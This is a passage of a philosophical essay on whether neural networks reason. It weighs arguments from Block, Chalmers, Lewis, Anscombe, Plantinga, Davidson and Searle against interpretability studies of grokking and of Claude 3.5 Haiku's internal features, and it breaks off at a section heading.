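The repaired argument says that a system reasons if it reaches its conclusions by tracking what supports what. A big enough lookup table would pass every behavioural test of tracking. It would have separate, correct entries for the box in the cellar, the garage and the attic, but it wouldn't reach those answers by tracking anything. Tracking therefore has to be a matter of process as well as results. The defender's other premise is that success on new problems requires such tracking. The size of the table helps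 support this premise because it rules out pure storage as the explanation of broad success, but it doesn't rule out a large but compact set of misleading cues.

### A file on a disk

A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Nobody thinks the drive is reasoning while it lies in a drawer.

A defender can agree that weights are only numbers, since the corrected conclusion was that the network reasons when it is running. But this leaves open what does the reasoning. It could be the running computation, the computation together with the text it produces, or the character that seems to be speaking.

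In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) asks a closely related question about what the conversation partner is. Congdon (2025) sets out the possible answers in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*.

| Candidate | What it is | Chalmers's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The weights, as an abstract set of numbers | No, because numbers compute nothing until hardware uses them |
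| A hardware instance | A particular group of chips running the model | No, because it serves many users at once, and a conversation can move to other chips |
| A virtual instance | A running copy of the model that different chips keep going over time | No, because a service can switch models during a conversation |
| A thread | A series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far | Yes |

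The text that one instance passes to the next holds a thread together, and Chalmers compares this text to memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* gives his comparison with an online shopping cart to explain how a thread can be real even when it is scattered over several data centres. Different machines also keep the cart going, and customers can still rely on it to hold what they put there.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because ten steps in a conversation might run in ten data centres with only a written record connecting them. He compares this to a patient whose doctor leaves and whose new doctor reads the notes. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two copies of the same model are much more alike than two doctors. If the second doctor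 had all the first one's memories and dispositions, it would be less obvious that anything had ended. They concede that this reply doesn't help when a service sends some questions to a smaller model.

Congdon adds that engineers could alternate between two companies' models, one token each. He expects the text would remain coherent, though he hasn't tried it. He therefore doubts that threads correspond to anything fundamental. In his view, there is only a series of single tokens, each produced by a set of weights from the text so far.

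### Reasoning with notes

For reasoning, it matters less whether one partner lasts through the conversation than whether one step makes use of another. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 in writing:

1. It writes that 17 × 20 = 340.
2. It writes that 17 × 4 = 68.
3. It reads both results and writes that the total is 408.

A different data centre could produce each line. The three machines and the text would together have done the multiplication, though no single machine would have. The last line is right because of the first two. The software may keep some activations from earlier tokens, but only to save time, since the same model can recompute them from the text.

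One can test whether the written lines are part of the process by changing them. If someone replaces 340 with 350 and the total changes from 408 to 418, the model was using the lines, and the best candidate for the reasoner is the running computation together with them. If the total stays at 408, there are at least two explanations. The model may have detected the error, or it may have computed the answer in its activations and written lines that played no part in producing it. In the second case, any reasoning took place in the computation alone.

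Accounts of reasoning differ over whether a relay like this is enough. Nwadike and colleagues hold that it can be, because they require only a chain of steps that depend on earlier ones. Boghossian requires someone who takes the premises to support the conclusion, so he would ask who that is. A mathematician who uses a colleague's lemma without checking the proof has taken the colleague's word for it rather than inferred it. On Boghossian's account, Birch's doubts about a lasting partner are also doubts about whether anyone did the multiplication.

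### The character

People who talk to a model usually feel that they are talking to somebody, such as a helpful assistant with a name. Keeling and Street defend the view that this character is real and has beliefs, desires and intentions. They think it emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each try to predict the other, and not inside any model, so for them it doesn't matter how many machines take part.

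Keeling and Street's argument relies on Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which is a pattern that can be described without listing every detail. In the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules, five lit squares can form a "glider". No square moves, but the shape reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps, so it is easier to predict what the grid will do by following the glider. Keeling and Street think that beliefs and desires likewise offer the only practical way to predict how a character will behave. In the film *Cast Away*, by contrast, Tom Hanks's character treats a volleyball named Wilson as a friend, but we can predict what the ball will do without attributing beliefs to it.

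They don't extend this to every character. When two friends play Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a bard, it helps to know what the queen wants, but the two players' minds explain the game more simply than four minds would. They argue that a conversation with a language model has no such simpler explanation. They present this as plausible rather than proven, and leave open whether Dennett's view of belief is correct.

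Block's table is a serious problem for that view. Crediting the table with beliefs would also be the most practical way to predict its side of a conversation, so by this test the character it produces would have a mind too. Chalmers avoids the problem by claiming only that a system has a "quasi-belief" if people can interpret its behaviour as if it had the belief. He admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has quasi-beliefs. One could define "quasi-reasoning" in the same way, but Block's table would have that as well.

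A character can also reason badly when the model playing it does not. Murray Shanahan describes a model as playing a range of possible characters at once, and a prompt can call up almost any of them. Suppose a user asks the model to play a pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then adds 4 while believing that he is still adding 2. Asked what comes after 1004, the pupil should say 1008. The pupil is wrong, but the model has answered the user correctly. To do so reliably, it has to keep track of both what the pupil believes he is doing and what he actually does. If there is good reasoning here, it belongs to the model rather than the pupil.

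## Whether the same objection applies to the brain

Anyone who denies that a network can reason because it consists of numbers has to explain how people manage it. A neuron doesn't reason any more than a weight does. It receives chemical signals from other neurons and, if they add up to enough, sends out an electrical pulse. Defenders of machine reason turn this comparison into the parity argument:

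1. If being wholly the product of unreasoning physical parts excludes reasoning, brains do not reason.
2. Brains do reason.
3. Therefore, being wholly the product of unreasoning physical parts does not exclude reasoning.

Step 1 assumes that a brain is wholly the product of such parts, and step 2 that the brain, rather than a soul that uses it, does the reasoning. Most critics of language models probably accept both assumptions. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that people who say AI is "just maths" often think of themselves as materialists but slip back into treating the mind as separate from the body. If so, the parity argument should trouble them.

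The parity argument removes an objection, but it doesn't show that any network reasons. A liver is also the product of unreasoning physical parts, so by the same argument, being physical doesn't stop it from reasoning. It still doesn't reason, because nothing it does amounts to reasoning. Another commenter on the blog made a similar point about Scott Alexander's post on next-token prediction, which the commenter said answers a bad objection without claiming that language models are as intelligent as people. The parity argument also doesn't answer objections about what networks do, such as Højer's complaint about consistency.

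### Haldane's atoms

Long before language models existed, some writers doubted that physical processes alone could explain human reasoning. In an essay about his own death in *Possible Worlds* (1927), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he would have no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true. They might be "sound chemically, but that does not make them sound logically". He would therefore have no reason to believe that his brain was made of atoms. Haldane concluded that matter doesn't wholly determine the mind, though the effects of drugs, alcohol and disease convinced him that the body limits it.

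Haldane later changed his mind. In 1940 he wrote "Why I Am a Materialist", an essay collected in his *Science and Life* (1968). He retracted the argument in a 1954 paper called "I Repent an Error", according to Karl Popper's *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*.

As Popper points out, the original argument fails because a computer can fully follow the laws of logic even though the laws of physics determine what it does. When a pocket calculator divides 7 by 4, currents flow as physics requires and the display shows 1.75. The physical explanation and the arithmetic are compatible. So a belief can be logically sound even if chemistry determines it.

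Popper nevertheless thought a revised version worked. He presents it as a dialogue between a physicalist, who believes that only physical things exist, and an interactionist, who believes that minds and abstract standards also affect the physical world. The interactionist says computers follow logic because people who understood logic designed them to. The physicalist answers that natural selection and schooling have shaped brains in much the same way.

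The interactionist replies that brains and computers both make mistakes, so there must be a standard that they fall short of, and this standard can't just be whatever most logicians accept. An inference is valid if no inference of the same form has true premises and a false conclusion, whether or not anyone accepts it. Popper concludes that materialism may be true, but that nobody can claim to hold it on rational grounds, since logical standards look like an illusion from a materialist point of view.

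Popper is right that logicians don't make an inference valid by agreeing on it. But a materialist about brains can accept this, and only has to deny that anything non-physical acts on the neurons. Similarly, a bridge that is too weak for its load fails to meet a standard that engineers can state mathematically, but it collapses only because of the load, the steel and gravity.

The dialogue doesn't cover neural networks. Nobody writes the rules of logic into a language model, so if its answers follow them, it must have learned to do so in training. The interactionist can still object that people wrote the training text and the programs that check the answers. A network that learned logic from human proofs wouldn't show that logic can arise in matter without help from minds.

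### Lewis and Anscombe

The literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis quotes Haldane in *Miracles*, first published in 1947, and argues against naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. If naturalism is true, Lewis argued, irrational causes produce every thought, and nobody should trust a thought that such causes fully explain, including the thought that naturalism is true. Philosophers call this the argument from reason.

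Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at the Socratic Club in Oxford in February 1948. According to Smilde's *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (2011), she agreed with him that this kind of naturalism was untenable but thought his argument was a faulty way to attack it.

Her best-known objection is that Lewis confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Wishful thinking is an irrational cause, and learning that a belief came from it is a reason to doubt the belief. The firing of neurons is a non-rational cause. A patient whose doctor tells him that a fever is making him suspicious of his family should reconsider his suspicions, but if the doctor tells him only that neurons are firing in his brain, he has learned nothing about whether the suspicions are justified. A blog series on the debate, *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013), adds that people know which causes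 mislead them only because they have seen those causes produce false beliefs. It doesn't follow that every non-rational cause produces false beliefs.

Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh, in *Critical Reread of a Debate*, list two more criticisms, one of which concerns the threat of scepticism. Lewis had questioned whether reasoning could be valid at all if naturalism were true. Anscombe asked what he could mean by this, since people explain the difference between valid and invalid arguments with rules and examples, and naturalism doesn't prevent this. Lewis admitted that "valid" was a bad word for what he meant.

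The other criticism is that there are different kinds of "full" explanation. If someone asks why Peter is boiling water, "because he wants a cup of tea" may be a full answer. A physicist who wants to know why the water is getting hotter needs a different answer, but it doesn't replace the one about tea. Anscombe applied the same idea to belief. If a man has good reasons for what he thinks, and they really are his reasons, his thought is rational whatever caused it.

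Saying that a network's output comes "only" from multiplications doesn't settle whether the network reasons. Suppose a model answers correctly that the box in the cellar is locked. A complete list of the multiplications would explain the output, but it wouldn't show whether the premises played a part as reasons. Anscombe requires that the reasons really be the man's own, and the dispute about networks is largely about what would meet that condition.

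### Lewis's revision

Lewis rewrote the chapter for a new edition in 1960. According to Smilde, Lewis replaced ten paragraphs with twenty-five and changed "irrational" to "non-rational" throughout the following chapter. The new version, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, distinguishes two senses of "because". In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", the word introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces a ground for believing that he is ill, not the cause of his illness.

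Lewis says that every thought is an event, so on a naturalist's view it must have a cause. But a conclusion is worth having only if it has a ground, and the existence of a good ground doesn't make anyone think of the conclusion. He therefore asks what grounds have to do with the beliefs people form. He answers that some thoughts cause others by mere association, as parsnips reminded him of his first school, but a thought can also cause another "not by being, but by being seen to be, a ground for it".

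This is close to the taking condition, which Boghossian defended half a century later. But Lewis goes further, because he thinks the truth someone knows must by itself determine the act of knowing it. He compares knowledge to hearing. If a bad cold fully explains the ringing in his ears, he isn't hearing a bell. Likewise, if anything other than the truth fully explains a belief, the belief isn't knowledge.

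Lewis then argues that natural selection could never produce this kind of insight. Selection can improve an animal's responses to light, from a light-sensitive spot to a human eye, but better eyesight doesn't bring an animal any closer to knowing what light is. People found that out by experiment and inference. Experience isn't enough either. A man who has always found fire where he saw smoke will come to expect fire, but Lewis says the man isn't inferring anything until he asks how smoke and fire are connected.

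Floridi and colleagues use the example of smoke and fire to make a similar objection about language models, but Lewis makes it about people and animals. If he is right, a good deal of what brains do isn't inference either, and a brain needs more than experience of smoke to infer fire rather than merely expect it.

The comparison with hearing can also count against Lewis. When somebody really hears a bell, a full physical explanation of the hearing includes the bell, because it traces the sound from there through the air to the ear and the brain. A full physical explanation of a belief could likewise include the fact the person knows.

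Logical facts are harder to include, because the fact that B follows from A produces no physical signal. But if training rewards a network for writing that 17 × 24 is 408 and penalises other answers, the truth of that equation helps explain why the network now writes 408. Dretske would call that truth part of the structuring cause. Lewis would say that training had merely improved a response. But his case rests mainly on eyesight, and eyes don't draw conclusions, so the example doesn't show what would happen if selection or training improved a system that did.

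Another reply to Lewis is that thoughts are brain events. The philosopher David Kyle Johnson uses this view, the mind-brain identity theory, to argue that reasons can be ultimate explanations of thoughts even if naturalism is true. If seeing that B follows from A is a brain event, a physical explanation describes the seeing in other terms and doesn't compete with it. A 2023 Pints with Jack essay defending Lewis replies that the theory isn't self-evidently a legitimate exception to his principle. That is fair, since calling an insight a brain event doesn't explain how a brain could have one.

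Anscombe considered the new chapter a real improvement. In 1981 she still thought Lewis hadn't explained what it means for the thing known to determine an act of knowing, but she thought nobody had yet answered his question about how grounds are connected with the beliefs people actually come to hold. Lewis and Anscombe have each been reported as saying "I won", and Smilde suggests it might be safer to say that both lost.

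### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" offers one answer to Lewis's question, at least for actions. Suppose a juror who votes to convict has heard strong fingerprint evidence but also wants to get home before dark. She has two reasons for her vote, but may have acted on only one of them. Davidson holds that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. If the juror's wish to get home caused her vote, the fingerprint evidence wasn't her reason, however strong it was.

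Brewer, in *Mental Causation*, sets out the two conditions that an explanation of an action by a belief or desire usually has to meet. The action must causally depend on the belief or desire, and the belief or desire must make the action intelligible as rational. A single state can meet both conditions, so the same thought could satisfy both of Lewis's senses of "because", even though the senses differ.

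Meeting both conditions isn't enough, as Davidson recognised. The fingerprint evidence might upset the juror so much that her hand shoots up by accident during the vote. The evidence caused the movement and also supports a conviction, but she didn't raise her hand for that reason. Boghossian's example of a depressive, whose thought of having fun causes the thought of suffering, poses a similar problem for inference. A causal theory has to say what the right kind of causation is, and no account of it is generally accepted.

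Davidson also has to explain what meaning contributes if physical properties are enough to move the body, which is the puzzle Dretske tried to solve. He can say that one event has both a physical and a psychological description. *Functional Explanations* (2014) asks how this helps if the psychological description is irrelevant to the causal explanation. It would then be hard to see how having a particular reason could be a cause of what someone does.

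The same question arises for a network, because its activations have their effects through their numerical values, not their meanings. On this point the brain and the network are alike, so critics can't use the difficulty against networks alone, and a solution such as Dretske's would apply to both.

Not everyone accepts the causal approach. Leiter Reports' *Two different pictures of how we are related to the world* (2011) quotes the philosopher Frederick Stoutland, who contrasts Anscombe's picture with Davidson's, in which people's basic relations to the world are causal. Kloosterboer, in *Anscombe's Approach to Rational Capacities*, calls analysing the capacity to reason in causal psychological terms the "reigning orthodoxy". She opens with Anscombe's remark that an inference is separable from the attitude of the person making it. On an approach like Anscombe's, finding the right inner cause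 may not be how we discover whether a person or a network is reasoning.

### Accepting parity and rejecting both

A defender of Lewis can agree that brains and networks are in the same position and still deny that networks reason. The argument would run:

1. If being wholly the product of unreasoning physical parts excludes reasoning, a brain can't reason by physical means alone.
2. It does exclude reasoning.
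3. People do reason, so human reasoning isn't wholly the work of a physical brain.

A network has nothing beyond its physical workings, as far as anyone knows, so on this view it doesn't reason. The parity argument can't refute this, because it assumes that the brain is enough for reasoning. It works against a critic who believes that people are wholly physical and that networks can't reason *because* they are wholly physical, but Lewis didn't hold both views.

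He would still face a difficulty that Haldane noticed. Alcohol and brain injuries impair reasoning as well as movement, so the brain does at least part of the reasoning. If a network with no immaterial part could track what supports what as well as people do, his defenders would have to say what the immaterial part adds in people. They could answer that it adds insight, without which tracking isn't reasoning. But then they would be rejecting a premise of the repaired argument, and the network's physical make-up would no longer be the main issue.

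### Plantinga's tiger

In 1993 the philosopher Alvin Plantinga proposed a related argument about evolution. Let $N$ be naturalism, $E$ the claim that human beings evolved as current theory says, and $R$ the claim that human ways of forming beliefs are reliable, so that most of the resulting beliefs are true. Plantinga argues that the probability

$$P(R \mid N \,\&\, E)$$

is either low or impossible to estimate. Anyone who accepts both $N$ and $E$ then has a reason to distrust their own beliefs, including those two.

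His argument relies on natural selection affecting beliefs only through behaviour. He imagines Paul, a prehistoric man who runs away whenever he sees a tiger. Paul might believe that the tiger will eat him, or he might believe that it is a friendly cat, want to pet it, and think that running away is the best way to do so. He survives either way, so selection wouldn't favour the true belief.

Plantinga adds that if each belief had roughly an even chance of being true, it would be extremely unlikely for 750 out of 1,000 to be true. For 1,000 independent coin tosses, the chance of at least 750 heads is about one in $10^{58}$. But beliefs are not independent. A person who sees well forms thousands of true beliefs by sight, and one who misunderstands how to carry a 1 gets many sums wrong.

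In one of the main replies to Plantinga, published in 1998, Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober point out that selection can act only on variants that occur. Plantinga would have to show that creatures with useful false beliefs were among those variants and did as well as creatures with true ones. The example of Paul shows why this is difficult. If he thinks that running away is the way to pet an animal, he will also run from a kitten he wants to pet. He also needs separate lucky mistakes about snakes and cliffs, when a general ability to recognise danger would protect him more simply. Fitelson and Sober also argue that doubt about whether most of our beliefs are true wouldn't defeat the more modest claim that a fair number of them are.

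Even if Plantinga's argument succeeded, it would show only that naturalists can't trust their reasoning. They could still be reasoning, since people can reason unreliably. A worry similar to his about useful mistakes applies to networks, because training can reward flawed shortcuts. Researchers can look for these shortcuts by giving a network new problems whose answers they already know. But they rely on their own reasoning to do this, and nobody can check human reasoning as a whole without relying on it.

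### Alexander's levels

Scott Alexander's version of the parity reply concerns goals rather than materials. He compares people and models at several levels, and thinks critics who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The outer process | Evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction | Companies, which design for profit |
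| The learning process | Predicting what the senses will deliver next | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | A model of the world and methods for solving problems | Probably also a model of the world, with methods of its own |
| The machinery underneath | Patterns of neural activity that nobody notices while thinking | Patterns of activations that look nothing like a list of word frequencies |

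Astral Codex Ten notes that a monk who takes a vow of celibacy does so with a brain that evolution optimised for reproduction. So the goal of the process that shaped a creature needn't appear in the creature's thoughts. Similarly, people learn facts about tigers because those facts help to predict what a tiger will do, but someone who meets a tiger thinks about the tiger, not about prediction.

The close match in the second row depends on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. Alexander treats it as the most powerful of the brain's learning algorithms and says neuroscientists increasingly see it as a key principle. He offers little evidence in the post beyond a definition from Wikipedia. He suggests that a child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but admits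 this oversimplifies. He also calls the match with next-token prediction very close but not exact. For example, what a person senses changes with what they do, whereas the pre-training text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

If predictive coding turns out to be wrong, or only a small part of how brains learn, the second row fails, but the rest of Alexander's argument doesn't depend on predictive coding. The example of the monk shows that the goal of a shaping process can differ from what the resulting creature thinks about, and it requires only the theory of evolution.

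The third row is weaker support for machine reason than it looks, because a network trained to predict text may or may not learn a model of the world. Alexander says that the structures learned by people and by AI systems both look like "good, normal thinking". Researchers have to examine a given network to find out whether that is true of it.

### Bodies and needs

Even if the objections about parts and goals apply equally to brains and networks, the two still differ in other ways, and critics can base their case on one of those differences instead. Some of these differences matter for reasoning, and others matter mainly for consciousness.

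One difference between a brain and a network is that a brain belongs to a living body. Philosophers influenced by Martin Heidegger, such as Hubert Dreyfus, argue that human intelligence depends on having a body and coping with the world. Somebody who is completely paralysed can still work out that the box in the cellar is locked, but they probably learned what boxes and locks are by handling them, which a network has never done. A body may therefore matter for reasoning by helping to give thoughts their content. It matters less for inferences that depend only on form, such as the one about wugs and daxes in the previous section. A body may matter much more for consciousness, because hunger, pain and tiredness all concern the state of the body.

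Animals also have needs. A thirsty animal has to find water or die, while a language model loses nothing if it gets a sum wrong. But reasoning about what is true doesn't require such needs. An accountant can work out a stranger's tax correctly without caring how much the stranger owes. She wants to be paid, but that desire isn't a step in the calculation.

Needs are more important for reasoning about what to do. Broome's marathon runner, for example, has to start with an intention. But a network could perhaps have intentions without needs, since Butlin allows that reinforcement learning can give it goals. Whether anything can matter to a system that feels nothing is a question about consciousness.

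### Learning and living tissue

Brains keep learning, while the weights of a language model usually stay fixed after training. This affects reasoning, but mostly over long periods. If a user shows a model a counterexample, the model can correct its answer for the rest of the conversation because the counterexample remains in its context. In a new conversation, it may make the same mistake again. Similarly, people with severe amnesia can follow an argument while they keep it in mind, even if they forget it by the next day, and few people would say that they can't reason or aren't conscious. But a mathematician without lasting memory can't build on last year's results unless somebody writes them down.

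Biological neurons are also more complicated than the units in a network, because their branches do some processing of their own. A brain has something like 100 trillion or more connections, compared with 1.02 trillion weights in Xiaomi's larger model, though this comparison is rough because a connection isn't the same thing as a weight. If one neuron can do the work of many artificial units, a network needs more units to do the same job. That may limit how well it reasons, but this is a difference of degree, like that between a large brain and a small one, and it doesn't settle whether a network could be conscious.

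Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), makes a stronger case for the importance of living cells. She asks whether a system made of something other than neurons could feasibly do what a brain does, and not just whether this is possible in principle. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. A process that can run on any material can't take advantage of the special properties of one material, so it tends to use more energy.
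2. Evolution had cheaper solutions available, which exploited the properties of living cells.
3. Brains therefore depend on those properties, and copying what they do in another material would cost far more.

Chemical signals are her main example. An electrical pulse in a neuron usually ends with the release of chemicals, whose effects depend on the shapes of particular molecules. She also cites an estimate that a brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, roughly 120,000 times as much. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a cluster can serve many people at once, but the gap is still impressive.

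Chirimuuta concludes that human-like general intelligence is unlikely without a breakthrough in bioengineering or in new kinds of hardware. This bears on whether machines will reason in practice, since a suitable machine may be too expensive to build. But her claim is about matching the brain's whole combination of robustness, adaptability and efficiency. A person who adds slowly is still adding, and a network that uses a lot of resources to solve logic problems may likewise still be reasoning.

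Chirimuuta discusses a distinction by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. Corkscrews come in many designs, but they all need parts rigid enough to remove a cork. A computation has no such requirement, so an adding machine can work with beads or voltages. If reasoning is like adding, the material matters only for speed and cost. The philosopher Zoe Drayson defends this view of computation. Chirimuuta replies that people invented digital computers to carry out formal procedures, but brains did not evolve for that purpose, so a mathematical model of a brain may leave out things the brain needs.

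### Searle's causal powers

John Searle would accept the conclusion of the parity argument, since he thinks that brains are machines and that they think. In his Chinese Room paper, he argues that a machine needs causal powers equal to a brain's to think, and that running a program isn't enough to provide them. He compares understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemistry, and says that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

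A simulation of addition, however, does add. If reasoning is tracking what supports what, a simulation of reasoning would reason too. The comparison with rain works only if reasoning also requires something a program can't reproduce, such as conscious understanding.

Searle himself would extend his objection beyond consciousness. He thinks a state can be *about* a burned hamburger only if the system has the right causal powers, and a system whose states aren't about anything has no premises to reason from. Theories such as Millikan's and Dretske's conflict with this view because they explain what a state is about by its history and use rather than its chemistry. Searle left it to science to discover which of the brain's powers matter, so his view doesn't yet provide a test for networks.

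## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can read every weight and activation in a network, change any of them, and run the same input again, which they can't do with a brain. This lets them test premise 3 of the repaired argument, that success on new problems requires tracking what supports what. High scores alone can't show whether that premise is true.

### Addition on a circle

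The most complete account of a learned procedure concerns a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

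The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations how the trained network adds. It places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. The sum 3 + 4 modulo 5, which equals 2, shows the steps:

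1. The numbers 0 to 4 are 72 degrees apart on the circle, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The first weights turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. These are −0.81 and −0.59 for 3, and 0.31 and −0.95 for 4.
2. The next layers combine these values using the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. The cosine is $(-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(-0.95) = -0.81$, and the sine is $(-0.59)(0.31) + (-0.81)(-0.95) = 0.59$. This is the point at 144 degrees.
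3. The last weights score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its place on the circle and this point. The number 2 is at 144 degrees, so it scores 1. The numbers 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

The real network uses five such circles. On one of them, each number is 14/113 of a full turn from the one before. With that circle alone, an answer that was 8 too high would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which would score 1. If all five circles count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the wrong one gets about 1.4.

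To test their account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, but removing all the other frequencies cut its loss by 70%. When they kept only the activations that the procedure doesn't use, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

Nanda and colleagues also followed the procedure as it developed. The network spent the first 1,400 passes memorising. The circular procedure formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, although the loss on both the training and test pairs hardly changed. The network then lost its memorised answers, and it did well on the test pairs only at this stage. They attribute the later phases to weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Without it or a similar restraint, their networks only memorised.

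The same network therefore had a low training loss both when it had memorised the pairs and when it had a general procedure. This is more evidence that order, in the sense of a low loss, isn't enough for reason. But it supports premise 3 in this one case, because the network got thousands of new sums right using a procedure that relates each answer to both numbers.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) concludes that a network's random initial weights determine which frequencies it adopts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

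Like the pocket calculator, this network reasons only if reliable tracking is enough for reasoning. It also takes the same number of steps for every sum, so it lacks even the form of search that the calculator's division has.

### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers often study larger models with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a car's speedometer carries information about the car's speed, but pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster. To find out whether the model uses an internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the model's output changes.

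In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play noughts and crosses, then gave them boards that can't occur in a real game. Probes distinguished these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer tested, but the models still proposed moves as usual.

Changing a state can also mislead, because a large enough change may just break the model. The evidence for a hypothesis is best when a change produces the specific new answer the hypothesis predicts and unrelated changes don't.

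### Intermediate steps in a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because individual neurons in language models usually have several unrelated functions, the researchers built a substitute model from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested the results on the original model.

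When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas, which the question doesn't mention. This suggests that the model hadn't just memorised the answer. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. After they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

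A stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. The Texas features served as a premise, since replacing them changed the conclusion to the one the new premise supported. This is good evidence for responsiveness to reasons. It also fits part of Nwadike and colleagues' definition, because an intermediate concept connects the question to the answer. But it doesn't show that the model took one thing to support another, which Boghossian requires. Lindsey and colleagues also found that a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the two steps.

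A medical example comes close to the kind of inference that Floridi and colleagues say models only imitate. The researchers gave the model the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen. They asked which other symptom to check for, and the model suggested visual disturbances. Its active features included some for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, a symptom of the bile disorders it had also represented. So an unstated hypothesis helped produce the first answer.

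This was a textbook case, however. In a harder one, the model suggested asking a breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis. The model's explanation of Bob's spilt coffee didn't include that kind of comparison.

The model can use the same internal step in very different settings. One feature responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

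The computation can also involve words beyond the next token. When the first line of a rhyming couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features changed the word at the end of that line. This is evidence against critics who infer from next-token training that a model can only be choosing the next word. However, the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they studied, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They therefore present their examples as proof that these mechanisms exist, without claiming to show how common they are.

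### Counting characters

Some text has a fixed line width. To predict a line break in such text, a model has to work out the width, how much of the current line is full and whether the next word will fit. If lines are 40 characters wide and the current one has 36, a space and the word "yellow" won't fit. The task is hard for a language model because its input consists of tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain.

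*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in the space of possible activations, with similar counts at nearby positions. Each feature responds to one stretch of the curve, much as a place cell in an animal's brain responds when the animal is in a particular place. The model then twists this curve to compare the count with the line width. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which studied the same task in freely available models, found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

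The model learned to count characters because counting helped it predict text, though nobody trained it specifically to do so. Gurnee and colleagues compare this ability to perception, and it is better evidence of representation than of reasoning. The finding fits the accounts of the simplest forms of inference in animals.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Nagar and Tan studied what three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights learn when their reward depends on giving the right answer. Before this training, the models chose a best move in at most 8% of positions, even when software forced them to use the required answer format. Afterward, they chose one in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and set-up.

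The networks' internal representations changed less than this improvement suggests. In the middle layers of the best model, the stage of the game became much more prominent, but finding the stage only requires counting the marks on the board. Strategic facts, such as whether a player must block a line, remained weakly represented, and probes could read them from the activations about as well before training as after it.

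The models' behaviour also suggests that they hadn't learned much about why a move is good. When a board is rotated or reflected, the best move changes position in the same way, yet the best model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. Some of these mismatches are harmless, because a position can have several equally good moves. But the same model's accuracy also fell from 73% when the board was described in words to 44% when it was drawn in keyboard characters. The reasons for a move are the same in both formats, so this is evidence that the model wasn't responding to them.

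Nagar and Tan conclude that the gains came from heavier use of what the prompt already shows. I think this is too strong. They measured the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any working, so, as they acknowledge, they would miss any concept that appeared only in the working. The models are also tiny by current standards. Near the end of the network, the activations did carry information about the move. Replacing them with activations from a board that had a different best move made the model choose that other move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with only 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board.

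### A word that starts the working

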